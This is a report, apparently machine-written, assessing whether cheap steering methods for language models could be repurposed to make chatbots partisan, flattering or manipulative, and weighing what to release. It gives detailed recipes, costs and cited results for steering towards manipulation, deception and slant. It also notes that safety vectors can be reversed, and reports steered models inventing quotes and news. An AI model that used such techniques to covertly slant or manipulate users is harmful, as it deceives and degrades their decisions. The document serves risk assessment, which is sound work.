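# Cheap Steering Methods for Language Models as Tools of Persuasion and Manipulation: Assessing the Risk and Deciding What to Release

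## What steering methods are and why their release needs a decision

A steering method changes one attribute of a language model's output, such as its politeness, warmth or political slant, without training a new model from scratch. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the research on steering aims to protect people by making models less insulting or more likely to refuse dangerous requests. But someone could use much the same code to try to make a model more flattering or partisan, so a method's developers have to decide how much of it to publish.

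The two uses may differ very little, as a recent system called NeuroSteer shows. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Black Box to Controller*. One of their aims is a model that takes more care with financial questions than with small talk. To make a model less toxic, they run toxic and non-toxic texts through it and record which of its internal features switch on more often for the non-toxic ones. They then amplify those features while the model writes. The paper applies the same procedure to sentiment, politeness and stance, meaning the side a text takes on an issue, and changes mainly the example texts for each. The team plans to publish a central component of the system for anyone to download.

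Chen and colleagues worked with small models that continue a piece of text and do not hold conversations. Others have steered chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot's warmth adjustable, from cold and formal to joking, talking about its feelings and trying to befriend the user. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction inside a model, then pushed the model towards either party while it completed phrases such as "Medicare for All would". In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used one method to steer 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, agreeableness, sycophancy and manipulation. These researchers find the adjustment in different ways, but they all make it inside the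 model as it generates text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from other parts of the text, transforms the result, and adds it to the token's list. Tam used Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, as did Bas and Novak. It has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. The model uses the final numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

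A language model's weights are numbers that give the strengths of the connections inside its network. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes inside its layers while it processes a particular text, so they differ for every question a user types.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the stages of training for non-specialists. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Further training on chosen examples and human ratings teaches it to do so. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window and often filters that block certain inputs or outputs.

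Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers use it only through a website or a paid API. Others release the model with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues also note that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one.

### Where steering acts

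Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a politer model collects polite answers and trains on them. The change stays in the model, so anyone who receives a copy gets it too.

A system prompt works through text alone. It is a set of instructions from the operator (the company or person who runs the chatbot) that the model reads before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) includes political system prompts that tell the model what "you believe", in milder and more radical versions. After a short label, the hardline authoritarian version begins "Order sanctified, control as salvation".

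The third route changes the model's activations, and its basic form needs only subtraction and addition. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through the model, record the activations for each at one chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures what separates the two prompts. When a user later types "I hate you because", they add the vector to the activations at that layer and run the remaining layers as usual. In their illustration, the model continues with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

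Many later versions, including the recipe of Bas and Novak, replace the two prompts with two sets of examples and take averages:

v = (average activations on examples with the attribute) − (average activations on examples without it)

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the model's activations at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and h′ is the activations after steering. The multiplier α sets the steering strength. A larger α steers the model more strongly, and a negative α steers it in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues used five strengths between −1 and +1 for their warmth vector, with zero leaving the model unchanged. They obtained their vector by training, as Tam did the partisan direction, but the multiplier works the same way.

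Someone could misuse this arithmetic in two ways. Anyone who has a vector that lowers toxicity can reverse its sign to try to raise toxicity, without any new data. Making a vector for partisan slant takes slightly more work, because someone must collect left-wing and right-wing examples and run the recipe again. Publishing a finished vector and publishing the recipe therefore carry separate risks. Only experiments can show whether the model's output changes as the arithmetic predicts in either case.

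### Harmlessness as a target

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. For chatbots, the usual target is an assistant that is "helpful, honest and harmless" (Ball and Hackemann, *Position*, 2026). A harmless model avoids output that would injure the user or other people, such as abuse, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for building a bomb. Many steering experiments focus on toxicity, which is only one kind of harmful output, roughly insults and hateful language. Researchers favour it partly because automatic classifiers can score it.

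Aligning a model requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues define alignment by reference to human intentions, values or norms, which they say may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Few people object when a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, but societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. A government can also define criticism of itself as harmful. Ball and Hackemann conclude that the owners of alignment methods can use them for whatever purpose they choose.

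A chatbot that is harmless in the narrow sense can still be slanted. It can be courteous, avoid slurs, refuse every dangerous request and pass a toxicity test while favouring one party in every answer about taxation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and covert bias

Persuasion is the broadest of these terms. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses it for influence on beliefs or actions that a person could at least in theory resist, which excludes coercion by threats. A chatbot that lays out the trial evidence for a flu vaccine and recommends getting it is persuading. In the paper's terms, this would count as rational persuasion because it relies on facts and reasons.

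In their scheme, manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases or mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. For example, a lonely user wants to cancel a subscription to a companion chatbot, and the chatbot replies that it will suffer alone if the user leaves. The reply tries to make the user feel guilty and misrepresents what the software is, without giving a sound reason to stay.

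Propaganda is persuasion that a government, party or movement directs at a mass audience to advance its cause, typically by selecting and repeating statements that may each be true. The chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, which Chinese rules require to conform to "socialist core values", are a nearly pure example. According to Ball and Hackemann, they refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and amplify the Communist Party's position on Taiwan.

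Covert bias is slant that the user does not know about and cannot easily see in a single answer. For example, a voter might ask a chatbot to compare two candidates' housing plans and get a reply in which every sentence is accurate, but cost estimates and critical experts appear only under one candidate's name. The voter would need many answers on many topics to notice the pattern. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a partly covert example. Musk publicly announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, but the change apparently came through the system prompt, as Ball and Hackemann report, and a user who had missed the announcement would have seen only the answers.

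The categories overlap, and scholars disagree about where one ends and another begins, especially for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds no consensus on a definition of manipulation and identifies incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the four elements of the competing notions.

Covertness is the most contested of the four. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as the feature that separates manipulation from persuasion, and measures it by how unaware people are of the specific ways a system tries to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation only as "often" covert. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge a philosophical objection that some manipulation happens in plain view. Their own example of a fitness coach supports this objection. The coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames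 the client about their body, and the client can hear both. They use the example to show that a single conversation can mix rational and manipulative persuasion, which makes the distinction hard to maintain in practice.

Definitions of harm also differ. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulation always wrongs its target, even when the attempt fails, because it undermines the person's ability to reason. Harm in the outcome arises only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

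The process definition is more practical for judging a method before its release, because reviewers can inspect a model's output long before anyone can observe its consequences in society. Inspecting the output can identify persuasion attempts, meaning output that argues for a position, whether or not anyone's view changes. But it can't establish the persuasive effect, which is the measured change in people's views after they read the output or talk with the model. A steering method might produce many attempts and have almost no effect.

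Intent is a simpler question for deliberately steered models than in the wider debate about AI manipulation. Much of that debate concerns systems that might learn to manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. When someone deliberately steers a model, the relevant intent is that of the person who chose the examples and set the steering strength.

### Dual use and the two questions

A method or finding is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biologists have dealt with this problem for decades and give extra review to a category they call dual-use research of concern. Calling a method dual-use does little to settle whether to release it, because almost any general tool is dual-use. People can write extremist pamphlets in a word processor, for example, and nobody proposes to withdraw word processors for that reason.

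A more useful measure is marginal uplift, which is what a misuser gains from a release beyond what existing tools allow. Bengio and colleagues apply the same logic to whole models under the name "marginal risk". An operator who wants a partisan chatbot can already write a system prompt that begins "You believe". A published steering vector helps this operator only so far as it does something the prompt cannot, or does the same thing better or more cheaply. For example, the vector might keep working when a user tells the chatbot to stop role-playing. Kirk and colleagues give this resistance to users' instructions as one reason they preferred vectors to prompts in their experiment.

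Developers of a steering method need to find out whether it works as well for manipulation as it does for safety, and to decide what to disclose. They can release the written description, the code, the example texts, the finished vectors or an already steered model, and they can give each of these to everyone or only to people they have vetted. Finding that the method works for manipulation does not settle what to release. Even a method that works very well for manipulation may add nothing to what a propagandist can do today, and researchers who want to detect or counter steering may need its details.

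This report first covers the access, data, computing power and skill that a steering method requires. It then reviews the evidence on whether methods that work for attributes such as harmlessness also work for slanted or manipulative output, and whether that output changes the people who read it. Using those findings, it estimates how much a release would add to what a misuser can already do, and examines whether users or outside auditors could detect covert steering. It then considers which of the life sciences' existing rules for publishing dangerous results suit open alignment techniques. The last part covers the decision about what to release, to whom and when.

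## Establishing what a method needs: access, data, computing power and skill

A steering method's requirements determine who can use it, and on which models. For instance, an influence campaign without programmers can write instructions for a chatbot, but it can't alter activations inside a model that a company keeps on its own servers. The main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are a system prompt, a steering vector, and fine-tuning with a small set of added weights.

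### System prompts

An operator who wants a warmer chatbot can write a suitable system prompt in minutes. The method requires no example texts or special hardware, and no more programming than any other chatbot does.

Prompting doesn't require the weights either. Anyone with a paid API account can send a system prompt to a closed commercial model, even though outsiders can't steer its internal activations. To compare prompts with their warmth vector, Kirk and colleagues wrote persona prompts at several levels of warmth for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

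The operator has less control, however. The provider can filter the output or close the account, and users can sometimes persuade the model to drop its role. When simulated users in the same comparison asked for a different style midway through a conversation, the prompted models' scores dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the score of the model with the steering vector barely changed.

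### Steering vectors in four steps

Making a steering vector requires reading a model's activations, and using it requires changing them. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can do both, and so can the company that owns a closed model. Customers of a closed model can only send and receive text. *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, a UC San Diego news release from February 2026, reports that researchers could not test one prominent steering method on closed models such as Claude.

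The procedure starts with two contrasting sets of examples. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that these can take very little writing. They take 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. In half of the prompts, they first insert a sentence such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." Only that sentence names the attribute, so they can make a vector for a different attribute by replacing it and keeping the 400 statements.

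The second step is to run every example through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. Each token has its own activations, so the researcher also has to choose a token, often the last one in the prompt.

In the third step, the researcher averages the activations within each set and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and someone wanted a politeness vector. Two polite texts give (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which average to (2, 1, 0). Two rude texts give (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which average to (0, 1, 1). The steering vector is the difference:

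v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

The second activation varies between the two rude texts, but its average is the same in both sets, so it contributes nothing to the vector. Averaging removes incidental differences only if they are balanced across the two sets. If all the polite examples were long, the vector would capture length as well as politeness, and the steered model might simply become wordy.

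The last step applies the formula h′ = h + αv while the model is answering a user. If the activations h are (1, 1, 1), a steering strength α of +0.5 gives:

(1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0.5)

A strength of −0.5 gives:

(1, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (0, 1, 1.5)

The first result is closer to the polite average than the original activations were, and the second is closer to the rude average. The software typically repeats the addition for every token.

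Turner and colleagues made their "Love" and "Hate" vector with activation addition, which uses only one pair of prompts. A vector made from a single pair is noisy. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that activation addition does not perform consistently across behaviours and prompts. They describe a successor, contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs, each made up of the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers attached.

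Computing a steering vector is quick even with hundreds of examples, because the model processes each example only once. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering in their own activations, extracted vectors for 500 concepts in about 30 minutes per model, or less than four seconds per vector.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets, even those that don't help tell the sets apart. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective way to find a vector, and the same team published a more developed version in *Science* in February 2026. The method uses the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in the activations matter for an attribute.

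The researchers label each example prompt 1 if it contains the attribute and 0 if it does not. For each layer, the algorithm then repeats two steps. First it fits a predictor that estimates the label of a new prompt from how similar its activations are to those of the labelled prompts. The similarity of two lists of activations, x and z, is:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

L is a constant that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. M is a square table of numbers that sets how much each direction counts. In the first round, all directions count equally.

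In the second step, the algorithm works out how the prediction f would change if the activations of each example shifted slightly. It combines the answers into a new M:

M = average over the examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient, ∇f(x), lists how much the prediction changes when each activation changes slightly. Directions that affect the prediction a lot get more weight in the next round. In the toy model, the second activation does little to separate polite texts from rude ones, so its weight would shrink. The method would then treat two texts that differed only in that activation as nearly identical.

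After several rounds, the researchers take the leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive, as the steering vector for that layer. They extract one vector for each layer and add them all while the model generates text, using the same kind of formula as before. The vectors can also be used to detect the attribute.

This method needs little computing power, though it sounds much more demanding than subtraction. According to UC San Diego, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute and fewer than 500 training samples on a single A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2020. GPUs are the type of chip that runs most language models. The method is fast because the language model processes each prompt only once, and the predictor has one adjustable number per example, a few hundred in all.

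The team tested 512 concepts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists their five classes: fears, types of expert, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas of well-known people. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", the article describes a training set of 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. The team has published its code, so a newcomer can use the algorithm without implementing it from the equations.

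### How Kirk and colleagues trained their vector

Both approaches derive the vector from activations recorded while a model processes prepared text. Cao and colleagues found that such a vector may not control what the model writes next. In one example, a question asks whether to claim some buried gold secretly or report it to the authorities. They attached the answer "(A)", for claiming it, and added a wealth-seeking vector made by contrastive activation addition. The model, a version of Llama 2, still recommended honesty. The activations recorded at the letter "A" apparently did not represent the behaviour it stood for.

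Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization, searches for a vector that changes the probability of whole answers. Each training example contains a question, an answer that shows the wanted attribute and an answer that shows the opposite. The vector starts as a list of zeros. The software adds it to the activations at one layer and calculates how much more or less likely each answer becomes. It then adjusts the vector to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

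loss = −log σ(β [log(pᵥ(wanted) / p₀(wanted)) − log(pᵥ(opposite) / p₀(opposite))])

Here p₀ is an answer's probability without the vector and pᵥ its probability with the vector. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.1.

Suppose the vector doubles the probability of a warm answer and halves that of a cold one. The expression in square brackets is then log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693, its value for a vector of zeros, to about 0.626. The software repeatedly adjusts the vector over thousands of examples and never changes the model's weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, it adjusts only the 4,096 numbers in the vector.

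On about half of the updates, chosen at random, the software subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite answer, so training prepares the vector for use in both directions. A developer who publishes a safety vector trained this way therefore also publishes an optimised version of its reverse. A vector computed as a difference of means can be reversed too, but nobody has tuned it for that use.

Kirk and colleagues needed far more data than the other vector methods, but they had other language models write it. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B a description of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding behaviour, three to five sample answers, and a scenario such as a user who wants emotional support. The models produced 5,510 test cases. Another model, o1-mini, rated these for coherence, relevance and realism, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored above seven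 out of ten. Many were multi-turn conversations. The researchers split these at each of the chatbot's replies, which gave 16,141 examples, and set 245 aside for testing.

Someone who wanted a different attribute could reuse most of this process but would have to rewrite the description and the sample answers. The models that generate the data would also have to produce the new kind of text without refusing.

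The computing requirements were also higher. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors at various layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on eight H200 GPUs, which are newer than the A100 and have more memory. They trained the vector they chose for ten rounds on nearly 16,000 examples, whereas a difference of means typically takes one pass over a few hundred.

A person who downloads a finished vector avoids all of this work, but the vector won't work on every model. It must have as many numbers as the model has activations per token, and those numbers must mean roughly the same thing in that model as in the one the vector was made for. Cao and colleagues successfully used vectors made for Llama 2 on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. One was a Chinese-language version, and the vectors worked on it even though their training data was in English.

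### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. The weights in a layer form large grids, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two much thinner matrices, B and A, and uses their product:

W′ = W + BA

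A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains almost 16.8 million weights. In the smallest version of LoRA, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. The result is a small file that people can share separately from the model or merge permanently into its weights.

LoRA learns from complete answers, so someone building a partisan chatbot would need questions paired with the slanted replies they want. These examples take more work to prepare than the labelled prompts used to make a steering vector, but LoRA may not need many. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) reports training LoRA on ten examples for each of several harmless tasks, such as translation and step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, o3-mini, wrote some of the answers. On average, LoRA did better than ordinary steering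 vectors on all four models in the comparison.

This result complicates the claim that steering vectors are a low-resource alternative to fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues motivate their work by saying that fine-tuning demands substantial computing resources. That is true of large training runs, but a LoRA run on ten examples needs much less computing power. Hsu and colleagues trained a component of their own steering method on the same ten examples with the same objective, which took about three minutes for an 8B model on one GPU. LoRA probably takes about as long at this scale, though its user also has to choose training settings.

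### The costs side by side

The table summarizes these requirements. The skill entries and the LoRA training time are estimates based on what each procedure involves. The other entries are mostly based on the experiments above.

| Method | Access | Data | Hardware | Time | Skill | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | API account or open weights | None | None of the operator's own for a closed model | Minutes | Clear writing | Lasts until the operator removes it |
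| Steering vector, difference of means | Open weights | From one pair of prompts to several hundred | One GPU for a small model | Seconds to minutes, plus tuning | Basic programming, with published code | Works while the software adds the vector |
| Steering vector, Recursive Feature Machine | Open weights | Fewer than 500 labelled prompts | One A100 | Under a minute, plus tuning | Basic programming, with published code | Works while the software adds the vector |
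| Steering vector, trained as by Kirk and colleagues | Open weights | 16,141 examples with paired answers, written by models | Eight H200s | Repeated training runs, plus tuning | Experience in training models | Works while the software adds the vector |
| LoRA | Open weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning | As few as ten complete answers | One GPU for a small model | Probably minutes for ten examples | Some experience with fine-tuning | Permanent once merged into the weights |

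A steering vector can be more permanent than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to bias terms, which are constants that a layer always adds. An operator could therefore build the vector into a copy of the model and distribute that copy, and its users would need no special software.

### What "cheap" leaves out

The Recursive Feature Machine's time of under a minute doesn't include the search for a good steering strength. If the strength is too low, the output hardly changes, and if it is too high, the text can become incoherent. The usual solution is to generate answers at a range of strengths and have a person or another model grade them. Hsu and colleagues, who include three of the *Science* paper's four authors, found that this search took about 65 minutes on average for Llama 3.1 8B and nearly three hours for the 70B version. Finding a usable strength can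 take more than sixty times as long as finding the vector.

The paper's own method cuts the search to between one and four minutes. Instead of using a fixed strength, the software calculates the strength from the current activations, using a second list of numbers called a sensing vector. In the toy model, a sensing vector might set the strength to half of the first activation. The software would then steer (1, 1, 1) at a strength of 0.5 and leave (0, 1, 1) unchanged. Training the sensing vectors requires ten complete answers, as LoRA does.

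Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the layer. When Turner and colleagues made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings, the vector worked best at layer 6 and less well at later layers. Kirk and colleagues tried layers between 9 and 41 of the 70B model and chose layer 31. *Steering Awareness* added its vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model, which meant layer 54 in a similar 70B model.

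The choice of token can matter even more. Each prompt that Davarmanesh and colleagues used ends with a few formatting tokens that cue the model to begin its answer, and they compared vectors made from the activations at four of these. Vectors from the token that opens the assistant's header steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about 75% of the fears in their test, while vectors from the token that closes the header steered it towards only about 10%. For moods, the closing token did better, at 99% against 73% for the opening token. Nobody could test every combination, because choosing among four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possibilities, or about 18 billion billion.

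Davarmanesh and colleagues automated the choice of token. At each layer, their software selects the token that draws most heavily on the inserted sentence, such as the one about fear of marriage. This and two other changes raised the share of the 512 concepts they could steer from less than half to about 95%.

These results should make reviewers cautious about failed tests. A reviewer who tries to produce partisan slant and gets none may have recorded the activations at the wrong token, and someone else could succeed with the same model and examples. The results also show how a method can come to require less skill once someone publishes code to automate a choice that used to take expert judgement or luck.

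Evaluation also takes computing power and human raters. Kirk and colleagues first tested their candidate vectors at strengths from −20 to +20, and found that the model behaved stably only between −2 and +2. They then collected 1.2 million scores from an automated grader within that narrower range. They also had 297 people try out and rate the steered model, and ran twelve standard tests of abilities such as coding and mathematics. Most of these tests showed little damage at strengths between −1 and +1, and more at ±1.5.

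A misuser could skip most of this work. Kirk and colleagues were preparing an experiment on thousands of people and had to show that warmth, rather than a side effect, explained the results. A propagandist could try five steering strengths, read a few dozen answers and pick the strength that produced the most convincing ones, at the risk that the chatbot becomes incoherent or makes obvious mistakes on topics nobody checked. Misuse would therefore cost less than careful researchers' bills suggest.

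An operator pays for hosting as long as the chatbot runs. Using a steering vector usually means running the model on owned or rented machines, because an ordinary API gives no access to activations. At two bytes per weight, a common format, an 8B model needs 16 gigabytes of memory and a 70B model needs 140. According to UC San Diego, the Recursive Feature Machine might also work on models small enough for a laptop. A laptop could generate posts or articles to publish elsewhere, but it could not serve a chatbot to thousands of people at once. Steering adds almost nothing to hosting costs, since it requires only one extra addition per activation.

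The operator also needs people to use the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through a research platform and paid them £12 an hour to talk to their chatbot. A campaign that starts from nothing would have to compete for users with free and more capable chatbots, or spread the model's output through social media accounts and websites. A company or government that already runs a popular chatbot has both the servers and the audience, so it would spend little on steering beyond the cost of making the vector.

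## Testing whether the method works as well for slanted or manipulative output

A steering vector takes few resources to make, but it may not have the effect its maker wants. A method that makes a model more polite could fail to make it partisan, or could do so only by ruining the text. Before release, reviewers can check this by comparing how well the method works on harmless and worrying attributes. Several studies discussed here cover parts of the range from harmlessness to one-sided argument, but none compares the whole range under the same conditions.

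### A matched comparison

A fair test uses one model and the same amount of data for every attribute. The attributes should include the one the developers care about, usually harmlessness, as well as tone, partisan slant and one-sided argument. The amount of data matters because it limits how strongly a vector can steer the model. When Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona, those made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. Developers who used 2,000 examples for harmlessness and 50 for slant could therefore underestimate the risk of slanted output.

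The test should also allow each attribute the same loss of fluency. To do this, testers can raise the steering strength for each attribute until a coherence score falls by a fixed amount, such as from 90 to 80 out of 100, and then compare how far each attribute has moved. If the model turns cheerful within those ten points but becomes partisan only after losing forty, the method works less well for slant. Using one strength throughout would not equalize the loss of fluency, because vectors differ in length and models differ in the size of their activations. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) settled on a strength of 2,000 for one model and 200 for another.

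Raw gains can mislead too, because attributes start from different levels. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of five steering methods, divide each gain by the room that was left for improvement:

effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

Suppose steering raises the share of harmless answers from 96% to 98% and the share of one-sided answers from 10% to 55%. Each change closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, so each has an effectiveness of 0.5. But the first figure is much less reliable, because two percentage points in a test with 50 prompts are a single answer. Reviewers should choose prompts on which the unsteered model's share is well away from both 0% and 100%.

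Reviewers can avoid producing a usable propaganda tool by testing on low-stakes topics. For one-sided argument, they can use questions such as whether cats are better than dogs or whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled. Partisan slant is harder to test harmlessly because it requires subjects on which real parties disagree, but a long-settled election or an old tariff dispute would work. Reviewers can then publish the scores and delete the vectors.

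Each result also needs three comparisons. The unsteered model gives the baseline. Prompting the model for the same behavior helps show whether steering achieves anything that plain instructions do not, and steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

### Tone shifts more easily than toxicity

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), a study of summaries, is the closest match to this design. It tested vectors for sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity, each built from 100 pairs of texts, at strengths from −5 to +5 on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. The models summarised chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers, and automatic classifiers scored the summaries.

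Sentiment changed smoothly with steering strength. The smallest Llama model's news summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08 without steering, close to neutral, which rose to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Summaries prompted for an optimistic emphasis averaged 0.27. Steering also changed topic and readability, although prompting worked better for making the language more complex.

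Toxicity barely changed until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the text was breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Developers who test only toxicity could therefore get a falsely reassuring result, because safety training targets abusive language much more directly than overly positive news summaries, which may contain nothing it discourages.

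The same study gives no usable result for harmlessness, because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity for a vector to reduce.

Testing vectors alone can also underestimate what an operator could do. In Gemma 12B, a prompt and a vector together shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. In one of the smaller Llama models, the combination produced toxic summaries that were still readable.

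Strong steering towards positive sentiment sometimes also led models to invent good news that was not in the article, and strong steering towards negative sentiment led them to invent bad news. Readability vectors caused much less invention. A fluency score could miss these made-up facts, so a test of slant also needs to check each summary against the source text.

Bas and Novak cover more kinds of behaviour, including manipulation. They compared steering against role-playing prompts on the same 8B model, and used GPT-4.1 to score each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour.

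| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Agreeableness, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Manipulation, deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Vegan advocate, pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

On these scores, steering is about as good as prompting for manipulation and related behaviours. But the comparison did not control for coherence. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, and strayed from the question far more often. Steering's two-point lead on the misalignment behaviours would probably disappear if both methods had to produce equally coherent text.

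### Partisan slant moves, but nobody has measured how far

Tam reports two measures of how well the partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B separates existing tweets by party. The direction correctly ranks a random Republican tweet against a random Democratic one about 94.5% of the time, and the two parties' average scores are 1.94 standard deviations apart. These figures don't measure how partisan the model's own writing becomes after steering.

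The direction also took 190,491 tweets to train, far more data than a lightweight method would use. Even with all those tweets, a simple difference of means at the same layer ranked only 71.5% of pairs correctly. Tam steered with the trained direction, so the results don't show how well a vector from 100 pairs would work.

Tam tested the steered model on 150 political prompts and describes the changes as systematic, but gives examples instead of a success rate. For example, when steered to the left, the model cited a think tank's finding that a $15 minimum wage would raise earnings for 41 million workers, and when steered to the right, it cited another think tank's estimate that the policy would cost the average family $1,200 a year.

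Two of the five political examples match the intended slant less well. On repealing Obamacare, the left-steered and right-steered models both opposed repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left-steered model quoted Barack Obama calling the idea a "grave threat", while the right-steered model ended by defending a 13-seat court as constitutional. Without blind ratings of the responses to all 150 prompts, a reader cannot tell which kind of result is typical.

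The model also attributed invented statements to real people. At the weakest steering strength Tam tried, it produced a quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks about a "massive tax increase", with a made-up percentage. This goes beyond slant, because misrepresenting information is a feature of manipulation, and the model did it without being steered to deceive.

The slant appeared on some subjects but not others. Asked about the American Dream, the left-steered model brought up the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, and the right-steered one brought up a podcast from the conservative magazine *The Federalist*. Recommendations for places to live also changed, from Portland and Seattle to Omaha and Tulsa. Advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same, so a reviewer who tested for partisan slant only with shopping questions would miss it.

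Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) report averages in *Bias Beyond Borders*, but they steered models towards neutrality rather than towards a slant. They gave models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social issues, in more than 30 languages. A classifier scored each answer from −10 to +10, with negative scores for left or libertarian answers and positive scores for right or authoritarian ones. They then steered two models with about seven billion weights each, after aligning the other languages' political directions with the English one.

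With steering, the average lean shrank by roughly two-thirds in English (from −1.10 to −0.37), Portuguese (from −2.49 to −0.78) and Zulu (from 2.62 to 0.90). The number of languages with a lean statistically distinguishable from zero fell from 14 of 32 to seven.

Steering can appear to remove slant more easily than it can appear to add it, because a model that answered at random or merely hedged more would also average close to zero. Nadeem and colleagues checked for this with an automatic quality score based on length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, but they did not have people read the answers. They also did not reverse the vectors to see whether a neutral model would become slanted. Their results support the idea that political stance responds to steering, but they do not show how large the effect is in the harmful direction.

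### Steering did not make a model start arguing

Completing a phrase with a slant falls short of trying to change someone's mind. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering makes a chatbot try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba.

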